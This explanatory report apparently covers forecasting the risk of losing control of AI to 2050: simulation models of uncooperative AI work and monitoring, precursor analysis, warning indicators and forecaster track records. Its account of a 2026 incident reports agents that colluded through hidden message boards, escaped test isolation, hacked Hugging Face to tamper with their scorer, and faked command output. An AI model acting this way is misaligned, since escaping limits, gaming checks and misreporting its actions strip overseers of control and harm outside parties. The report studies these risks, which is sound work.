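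U′ = γ × ((1 − X)W / N − U), with N = C + H + rU − dXW.

N is all new work. The term dXW is the work that safeguards destroy, for example when a filter blocks an output, while the rest of what they catch becomes cooperative. The equation pulls U towards the uncooperative share of new work, and γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. (EleutherAI allows humans and AI to have different leakage rates, but its central values are equal.)

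Three stocks determine X. B is misbehaviour that people have documented but not fixed, S is misbehaviour they have fixed, and E is the stock of failures their methods miss:

B′ = m(C + H)/N − fB − B

S′ = fB − S

E′ = p + amU/N − E

X = S / (B + S + E)

Here m is how much new monitoring each unit of work produces, f is the rate at which people fix documented problems, p is the rate at which new failures appear as automation grows, and a is the advantage of evasion over monitoring. Each equation ends by subtracting the stock itself because a given amount of monitoring covers less as AI work grows.

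### Where the values come from

| Parameter | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share at the start | 5% | Observed misbehaviour of about 2.5%, assuming people observe half |
| Leakage, k | 0.062 | Calculated by assuming the 5% is currently stable |
| Self-propagation, r | 1 | Assumption that both pools propagate equally well |
| Fix rate, f | 1.27 | Decline of known misbehaviour across Anthropic's models |
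| Evasion advantage, a | 2 | Judgement |
| Turnover, γ | 1.75 | A major model release about every six months |
| Destroyed share, d | 0.7 | Rough estimate; has little effect on the results |
| Human work per unit of AI work, H | 5 | Estimate that AI speeds up AI developers by about 20% |

The 2.5% comes from two kinds of evidence. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6% to 4.8% of several models' responses in ordinary use. Google DeepMind's audits found that its Gemini models sabotaged about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, though the rate fell to a fraction of a percent in more natural scenarios. The evidence is weaker for the assumption that people observe half of all misbehaviour. In tests, monitors caught between 30% and 90% of agents' hidden side tasks, and organisations themselves discover about 43% of the cyberattacks on them.

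Almost nothing supports the value for self-propagation. Independent evaluators agree that current models can't replicate on their own in the wild. EleutherAI nevertheless treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating because it expects this assumption to become more accurate as AI advances. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is self-propagating, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. EleutherAI also has no strong reason for setting the evasion advantage at 2 and says it could be 10.

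### From 5% to 25%

With the central values, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles near 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk but calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

The equations show why the share rises even though nobody becomes more careless. At the start, humans do five sixths of the work. Uncooperative AI accounts for less than 1% of all work, so self-propagation contributes little. With 28% of misbehaviour fixed, about 5.1% of new work is uncooperative, and U hardly moves. Once human work is negligible in comparison, the same 5% share of AI work produces

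0.72 × (0.062 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 0.98 = 8.0%

of new work. The share therefore starts to climb. Without self-propagation, leakage could not push it much above 5%.

As the share climbs, monitoring gets worse. In the equations' long-run solution, when U reaches 25%, people observe only about 34% of misbehaviour and have fixed about 19%. They would see misbehaviour in about 8% of AI work, a third of the true rate.

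The 25% figure should be treated with caution because the model is meant for situations in which cooperative AI dominates. If a quarter of AI work were uncooperative, those systems might fight the others instead of only avoiding detection. The cooperative side might run out of capacity to correct them, or developers might move resources from building AI to fixing it. The model includes none of these possibilities, so it's safer to read the result as a forecast that the uncooperative share will pass 10%.

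### Small changes that flip the result

Increasing self-propagation by only 3–4% raises the uncooperative share to 100%, which counts as a takeover in the model. This happens because the share is only weakly held at 25%. If half of AI work were uncooperative, that half would produce 49.2% of new work, so the share would fall slowly. If self-propagation were 4% stronger, that half would produce 50.1%, and the share would keep rising.

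Leakage matters almost as much. Halving it brings the long-run share to just under 10%, the same effect as weakening self-propagation by about 30%. Changing only the human side, such as leakage from human work, makes no lasting difference, because human work becomes a negligible part of the total.

Developers could also reach the safe side by spending more, either to triple the monitoring effort or to raise the rate of fixing problems about sixfold. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves the share at about 8%, because people can fix only the problems they have observed. EleutherAI concludes that the world currently underinvests in safety, but this conclusion depends on the same uncertain values.

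To explore the uncertainty, EleutherAI repeatedly drew seven of the parameters at random. In 35% of these simulated worlds, the share stayed below 10% in the long run. That figure depends on the ranges the modellers chose, so it isn't a 35% probability of staying safe. For example, they drew self-propagation uniformly from 0.85 to 1.35, so more than 60% of the draws were above the level that tips the central case into takeover.

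The central case also assumes that leakage and self-propagation stay constant. When EleutherAI let both vary over time, the proportion of safe worlds fell to 20–29%, depending on the size and type of the swings. A bad period can do lasting damage, while a good one doesn't make the world permanently safer.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes a much larger change, in which a new model suddenly becomes almost entirely uncooperative. EleutherAI represents this by raising leakage to 0.9. Keeping the uncooperative share just above 10% would then take about a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and fixing. A sudden jump like this would be visible because the new systems would need time to undermine monitoring, whereas a slow rise to the same level might leave no obvious sign.

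### A clock that counts doublings

The equations measure time by the growth of AI work, not in years. U′ is the change in U while AI work grows by a factor of about 2.7, or 1.44 doublings. This lets EleutherAI avoid forecasting the speed of AI progress. If faster progress speeds up everything in proportion, the world follows the same path in less time.

Projecting dates requires adding a forecast of automation. For its rough conversions to dates, EleutherAI uses a doubling time of five months, which falls between estimates based on AI companies' revenue and those based on their computing power and algorithms. At that rate, AI work matches human work after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after the match, and it takes more than five years after the match to pass 20%.

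If the share doubles every five months from mid-2026, it passes 10% in late 2028. With a doubling time of three months, it passes 10% in late 2027, and with seven months, in late 2029. If it doubles only every two years, the date is 2037, and at five years per doubling it is 2054, after the target date. Doubling every five months until the end of 2050 would multiply AI work by about 500 quadrillion, so the pace has to slow at some point, as it does for the task horizon.

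The slower dates also assume that fixing problems slows down along with automation. That may be wrong, in which case slower progress could make the outcome safer as well as later. EleutherAI calculated the fix rate from two calendar times, the roughly four months it takes scores for known misbehaviour to halve and the roughly five months it takes AI work to double. If people kept fixing problems at that speed while automation doubled every 24 months, the fix rate would be 24 / 4 = 6 instead of 1.27. With the other values unchanged, the uncooperative share would settle at about 11% instead of 25%.

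### From a share to a probability

Even with dates, an uncooperative share of 25% doesn't mean a 25% chance of losing control, because people might still be able to shut every system down. As with the capability–control gap, a forecaster needs a rule to convert the share into a yearly hazard, and the choice of rule can affect the forecast more than the simulation does.

Suppose the hazard of losing control is 0.2% a year when 5% of AI work is uncooperative, and that this share rises steadily from 5% to 25% between the start of 2027 and the end of 2034, then stays there. The probability of losing control by the end of 2050 is 19% if the hazard is proportional to the share, but 62% if it is proportional to the square of the share, perhaps because uncooperative systems can help each other.

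*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes both a calendar and a hazard. In this economic model, a company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Capability raises the hazard, and a growing stock of safety knowledge K lowers it:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−K).

A month of safety research at the company's usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Researchers can also use the model to test policies. Under one policy, the company does only safety research for a year, then resumes development and puts its spare computing power into safety too. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than in the main case.

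However, the model derives the 8.3% from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. The model also covers only the takeoff, which lasts 18 months at full speed, so it couldn't simply replace EleutherAI's model in a projection to 2050.

### When policy responds

EleutherAI's model holds policy and the share of effort going into safety constant. This is reasonable for a few months but not for decades. If a major policy change has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of no change is 81% over two years and 8% over 24.

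Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. A simulation that held policy fixed would have projected development continuing without this pause.

Epidemic models had the same problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that many models based on how the virus spreads substantially overestimated deaths, probably because people changed their behaviour and governments imposed restrictions as the pandemic worsened. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* reports that only one of the models used to forecast deaths explicitly assumed that governments would respond this way.

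*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared models of US COVID-19 deaths. Models tended to make better long-term predictions if they represented how the disease spreads and how people would react, or if they reset their starting values to match current conditions before each forecast. This supports modelling AI misbehaviour and people's responses together, and resetting the simulation's starting values whenever new audit results arrive.

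The response is hard to estimate in advance. In the simulation experiments of *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, estimates of people's reactions made before an epidemic's first wave were poor, even with good data and a sound model, because people had not yet reacted. There has been no AI disaster on that scale, so any estimate of the response to one is mostly a guess. A simulation that holds policy fixed probably overestimates the risk if people respond well, and underestimates it if competition weakens safeguards.

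Another 2026 simulation, *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, does include a response to harm from AI. Harm angers the public, which leads to regulation that limits further progress, though industry lobbying slows the regulation. A smaller version of the model shows how fast regulation would need to respond. In one example, AI capability starts 10 points above the level regulation can restrain, and grows each year by 30% of the remaining gap. If the level regulation can restrain rises by 20% of the gap each year, the gap keeps widening. If it rises by 40%, the gap shrinks, but capability still grows by another 30 points before it levels off.

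### False precision and unclear definitions

Critics of such simulations say that exact numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. The pausing model's builders reply that having to specify every link instead exposed assumptions they hadn't noticed, and they use the output mainly to check their reasoning. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that simulations help people find unintended consequences of a policy rather than predict the future.

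Johnston also gives his own predictions little weight as forecasts, because they depend heavily on leakage and self-propagation, which he could not estimate well. He still thinks further work could make such a model useful. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated summary, argues that the model can turn a dispute about the overall risk into smaller questions that researchers can investigate. That is a good reason to build such a model, but it doesn't justify quoting the 25% figure as an estimate.

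Readers also questioned the division into two pools. One pointed out that cooperation can be harmful, as when AI systems collude, and that it might be better if misaligned systems ignored each other. In the model, cooperation means cooperation with human oversight, so collusion against that oversight would count as uncooperative. But an auditor could easily put behaviour in the wrong pool. EleutherAI relies on later audits to correct such mistakes, which works only if auditors get better at recognising what people should want from AI.

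The same reader asked whether more sensitive audits would also raise more false alarms. Suppose 5% of AI work is uncooperative and an audit catches half of it. If the audit also wrongly flags 1% of the cooperative work, the reported misbehaviour rate is 3.5%. If a new audit catches the same half but wrongly flags 3%, the reported rate rises to 5.4%, although the AI hasn't changed. EleutherAI found that newer audits in Anthropic's published reports tended to give the same models worse scores. It interprets this as better detection, but the scores alone don't rule out more false alarms. In the simulation, corrections never fall on cooperative work by mistake.

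### A possible warning system

EleutherAI hopes that a better version could warn people before they lose control of AI. Its simulations suggest that even a simple rule would help. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI work matches human work, 60% of simulated worlds end safely, compared with 35% overall. If it is higher, 29% do. The same test separates the worlds better when AI does five times as much work as humans, with 79% ending safely if misbehaviour is no higher than today and 22% if it is higher.

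However, a low reading can't prove the world is safe. For every safe path in the simulations, there was a dangerous one whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe path's rate indefinitely. High readings are more informative. If there were few false alarms, an observed rate of 20% would mean the true rate was well above the 10% line.

EleutherAI therefore recommends keeping old models, audits and records of how developers used the models. Researchers could then run new audits of an old model on the kind of work it did. If each new audit finds less additional misbehaviour than the one before, the researchers may have found nearly all of it, and they can estimate how much the original audit missed. This takes time, so developers might have to use older, better-understood systems to build new AI while they wait.

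Johnston imagines a system with three zones. In the green zone, uncooperative AI is rare and the measurements work well. In the orange zone, the risk is still low, but developers or governments have to act to return to green. In the red zone, the risk is too high or the measurements have become unreliable. The system would have to give people enough warning to act before the world entered the red zone, because it couldn't reliably detect that this had already happened. Using the system would also require independent evidence that the world had started in the green zone.

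Some warning systems would not need a simulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes adapting indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use, to monitor the risk of losing control of AI.

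## Checking a projection against events so far

No AI system has yet permanently escaped human control. This is very weak evidence against the higher projections, because even under nearly all of them, most years would pass without a loss of control.

### What a quiet record rules out

Suppose the event has the same probability p every year. The chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often reject any value of p that would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives this test is the 95% upper limit:

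p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four years have passed without a loss of control, and the upper limit on the risk is 53% a year. After 24 such years, it would be 12% a year.

The test rejects only values of p that made the event at least 95% likely within the period observed, however long that period is. If the world gets from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050 without losing control of AI, the test will reject only projections above 95% for those 24 years, or about 12% a year. The LEAP experts' medians for rapid progress imply a hazard of about 0.21% a year from 2031 to 2050. Rejecting that figure would take more than 1,400 years without a loss of control.

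Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives a longer record. Seventy years without a loss of control lower the limit to 4.2%. But the programs of the 1950s could not have escaped anyone's control, and AI may still lack dangerous capabilities today.

### Comparing two forecasts

A reader can learn a little more by comparing how likely two forecasts made the outcome. If forecaster A gave an event probability a, forecaster B gave it probability b, and it doesn't happen, the evidence favours B over A by odds of (1 − b) to (1 − a).

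In November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR's technical staff published an open letter to his family that put the risk from AI at about 50% by the end of 2030. Deccan Chronicle covered the letter in *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). If another forecaster gave the same event a 1% chance and it had not happened by the end of 2030, that outcome would favour the lower forecast by 0.99 to 0.50, or about 2 to 1. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible would then give the lower one a 66% chance of being the better forecast.

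| Higher forecast | Lower forecast | If nothing happens, odds for the lower | If it happens, odds for the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% by the end of 2030 | 1% | 2 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 10% by 2050 | 1% | 1.10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 5% by 2050 | 1% | 1.04 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050: experts' 62% | The public's 35% | 1.7 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

If no catastrophe happens by 2050, that result will be almost useless for deciding between a 5% forecast and a 1% forecast. It would take more than 70 independent results like that to favor the 1% forecast by 20 to 1, and there will be only one. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but by then a better estimate would be of little use.

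The last row compares the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts with the public's forecasts for an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. People would be around to learn from the result, whether or not the event happens. It would be moderately informative about those forecasts, but not necessarily about whether AI systems will escape control.

Jurkovic's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. If governments or companies do, and 2030 passes safely, his 50% will not have been tested. Forecasters may also find it hard to agree on whether the condition held. Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which a forecaster could reasonably consider too short to count. The event being forecast also needs a definition, because the dangers he describes, according to Sakshi Post's *AI's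 Rapid Growth Raises Fears Over Jobs, Safety and Humanity's Future*, include criminals using AI to make biological weapons, which could cause a disaster without anyone losing control of AI.

### Only survivors can check

Nobody will ever record that a forecast of human extinction came true. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this kind of bias in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. If a catastrophe has a probability P of happening, and observers have a probability Q of surviving it, the share of surviving worlds with the catastrophe in their past is

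PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, this comes to 9%. Survivors who estimated the danger from their own history would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

If Jurkovic's 50% forecast is exactly right and every AI disaster means extinction, humanity survives to 2031 in 50 out of 100 imagined worlds. In all 50, the 1% forecast appears more accurate than his. Survival could still be some evidence for the 1% forecast, under which 99 worlds would survive rather than 50. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should count their survival as favoring the 1% forecast by the full odds of about 2 to 1, given that they could not have observed anything else.

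The bias is much weaker for loss of control, because most losses of control would leave people alive to notice. Redwood Research's estimate implies that a quarter of takeovers would leave no survivors. If takeovers happened in half of all worlds, 43% of the worlds with survivors would have had one, which is not far below the true rate of 50%.

### Warnings that people heed

A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. Programmers spent the late 1990s repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few important systems failed on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated. The COVID-19 models that overestimated deaths are hard to judge for the same reason.

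Suppose a forecaster warns of a 50% risk by 2030, governments respond, and the response cuts the risk to 5%. In 2031 a critic points out that nothing happened and that another forecaster had said 1% all along. The critic's comparison is mistaken because the 50% was the risk without a response, and nobody saw what would have happened without one.

Forecasters can protect themselves by publishing two figures in advance, for example 50% without a slowdown and 5% with one. If the slowdown comes and no loss of control follows, the 5% figure is the fair one to compare with a rival forecast of 1%, and the outcome favors the rival by only 1.04 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The reader then learns even less about who was right. Publishing two figures also gives forecasters an easy excuse, because almost any precaution could later be credited with preventing a loss of control. Forecasters therefore have to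 state beforehand how large a response would be needed for the lower figure to apply.

### The 2026 incidents

Forecasters look for precursors because the catastrophe itself offers so little to check. The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the safeguards for these tests, but the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left one another messages in a shared internal system, found a way onto the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They also entered an application on another company's cloud platform and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

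METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. The results appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason for attacking, according to the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They mistakenly expected the scorer to check whether they had found their answers by the intended method. OpenAI found that its version made no such check, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

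Two details make the incident more worrying as a precursor to loss of control. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then carried on. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. However, the fakes the investigators saw were all simple tests that a reader would easily notice, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Cheating on an exam is also a much narrower aim than gaining lasting power.

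OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. The agents rebuilt their message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. Two months later, another internal model got onto the internet, which led to OpenAI's September pause.

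OpenAI could still stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, so these events were not the kind of loss of control being projected. But they show that agents can get past technical barriers, work together and attack outside systems without anyone telling them to. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last one we get.

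How far a forecaster should raise an estimate after this depends on how much more likely such an attack would be if AI is very hard to control than if it isn't. Suppose the forecaster had put the chance that AI is very hard to control at 10%. If the attack was twice as likely in that case, the chance rises to 18%, and if it was five times as likely, to 36%. If careless testing would have led to something similar either way, the chance hardly changes. No one has data on this ratio, so two people can read the same reports and reasonably reach different probabilities.

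### How nuclear regulators count near misses

Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to study, but they can estimate how likely a near miss was to become one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed accident precursors since 1979. For each event, its analysts estimate the probability of damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong. They treat an event as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The regulator estimated the conditional probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

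As a simplified example, suppose a plant loses its outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the second generator has a 5% chance of failing too, and operators then have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. Analysts can estimate the rate of core damage, even if no reactor has melted down, by adding up these probabilities for all the precursors in a period and dividing by the total operating time. If 100 reactors run for ten years, and the conditional probabilities of their precursors sum to 0.05, the estimated rate is 0.05 / 1,000, or one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years.

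The calculation needs a count of exposure, a reasonably complete record of events, and a known path from each event to the accident, none of which exist for AI.

A reactor's exposure is the time it operates, but nobody publishes how many AI agents run each day with access that could be dangerous. It also isn't obvious what to count, since the attack on Hugging Face could be one event or 700. Even a count of agents would not be enough, because some tasks are far riskier than others. The test had 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task the models had never solved was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved. A developer that gave its agents fewer impossible tasks might see far fewer incidents with the same model.

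The record is incomplete even for this unusually well-studied case. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agents had been using message boards since May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation also didn't cover how well the safeguards worked or the full extent of the break-in. Incidents that a company notices but keeps to itself leave no public record. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting, which would help with these incidents but not with those that nobody detects.

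The hardest problem is that the path from an incident to a loss of control is poorly understood. A nuclear engineer can list the pumps and generators that prevent a power cut from causing a meltdown, and knows from testing how often each one fails. For the Hugging Face attack to have become a loss of control, the agents might have had to copy themselves to computers that OpenAI didn't run, keep those copies going, and resist everyone who tried to shut them down. If each of these three steps had a 50% chance, the probability of the attack becoming a loss of control would be 12.5%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be one in a million. Forecasters have almost no failure data to help them choose between these figures.

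Investigators could narrow the range. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last question is similar to the one a nuclear analyst would answer by calculating a conditional probability. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

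Such work would also test the claim in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident. The outside investigators did not check this claim, which matters a lot for the estimate. If it is true, the attack mainly shows how risky tests with reduced safeguards are, and is weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use.

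### The October 2026 review of experiments

Experiments also provide evidence, and they can study one dangerous ability or tendency at a time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. If a study failed seriously on any of these criteria, its evidence was labelled "speculative". Of the other studies, those that were reasonable on most criteria were labelled "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on their results, and the rest were labelled "weakly" plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the labels for each property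 into one judgement. For example, one study of situational awareness was labelled "highly implausible", but weaker studies found the opposite, so the overall judgement was "weakly implausible".

| Property | Assessments | Judgement | With stricter scoring | With more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (carrying out plans independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
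| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits only the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
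| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They don't combine the eight judgements into an estimate because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. A forecaster would therefore have no basis for turning "weakly plausible" into a figure such as 5% or 20%.

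The studies' main weakness was realism. None did well on whether its result would carry over to real use, and most experiments on deception prompted or strongly guided the model towards it. Better experiments can only partly fix this, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape and survive would be too dangerous to run responsibly. The selection of studies was also biased, because the reviewers favoured influential work, and striking positive results attract more attention than null results.

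The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents broke into another company's working systems, which fills part of the gap in realism. OpenAI reports that they also reasoned explicitly about how their evaluation worked and planned around it. This looks like situational awareness, the one property that the reviewers judged implausible. However, the agents had found the test's paper and code online, so they may have learned about their situation from those. It is similarly hard in experiments to separate self-knowledge from memorised text.

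Whether an event counts as loss of control also depends on the definition. Uuk and colleagues say loss of control happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The Hugging Face attack arguably met that definition for several days, but it fell far short of the stricter one used for projections to 2050.

### Warning indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology wants to track such evidence as it arrives. During the Cold War, intelligence agencies listed the preparations an enemy would probably make before attacking, then watched for them. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. The institute proposes seven indicators for loss of control:

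- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned during use

It adds six warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these behaviours. At level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use. At level 3, there are consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 applies if incidents are widespread, a single case shows three or more indicators, or there is strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

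The institute doesn't say which level the world is at, and the Hugging Face attack shows why it would be hard to decide. The attack began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents took resources without permission, faked some of their output and harmed a real company, which all point to level 4. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The institute's levels could provide one, but people who have to respond quickly would first need to agree on how to apply them.

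Some indicators are also too broad to distinguish dangerous systems from merely unreliable ones. The Institute for Security and Technology counts insecure code from AI assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, and an assistant can do so without being harder to control.

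An indicator is useful for checking a projection only if it is much more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose 95% of dangerous worlds and 90% of safe ones would show some deception by 2030. Observing it would favour the dangerous world by only 1.06 to 1, while its absence would favour the safe world by 2 to 1. Now suppose that in 20% of dangerous worlds and 1% of safe ones, an agent would by 2030 have kept copies of itself running for a month despite its developer's efforts to stop them. Seeing this would favour the dangerous world by 20 to 1, and not seeing it would favour the safe one by 1.24 to 1. Forecasters who publish figures like these with a projection to 2050 give readers something to check within a few years.

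## Checking the forecasters who make the projections

Many of the forecasters who made these projections have also made forecasts that can now be checked. If those who got them right mostly agreed about the long-run risk from AI, readers would have a reason to trust their estimate of that risk, even though nobody can check it directly.

### The first 38 answers

The best test so far comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of its questions, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

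Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

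Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

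Success on questions like these is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict loss of control. Someone who always predicts no change gives loss of control a probability of zero, and will be right every year until it happens.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

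| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depend on how quickly language models improved, so they may amount to a single piece of evidence, which would favour the experts by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the groups' probabilities.

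Other forecasters made the same mistake. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports on an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU. After the first year, actual scores were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' predictions, and the experts its author spoke to had also expected less progress.

In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. In all six cases, experts expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, so the AI experts may have done better because they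 were optimistic about their field rather than because they understood it better.

### Accuracy and estimates of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results so far therefore give little reason to prefer the experts' median estimate of a 3% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or vice versa.

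A real relationship could still exist. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on who scores well, which would make a weak relationship hard to see. A reader could also argue that only the AI questions matter for judging AI risk, and the more worried group did better on the four results in the table.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Even a clear win for one side would mostly show which group better predicted how fast AI develops, and that group could still be wrong about whether people can control it.

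### Forecasts over 25 years

There is very little evidence about how accurate people's forecasts are over periods as long as the 24 years from 2027 to 2050. The closest evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced the idea of superforecasters. In 1988 he asked 13 people to estimate the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people a similar set of questions, and also asked whether various national borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and the results appear in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

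To compare forecasters, the researchers mainly used the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability f, the score is

(f − x)²,

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

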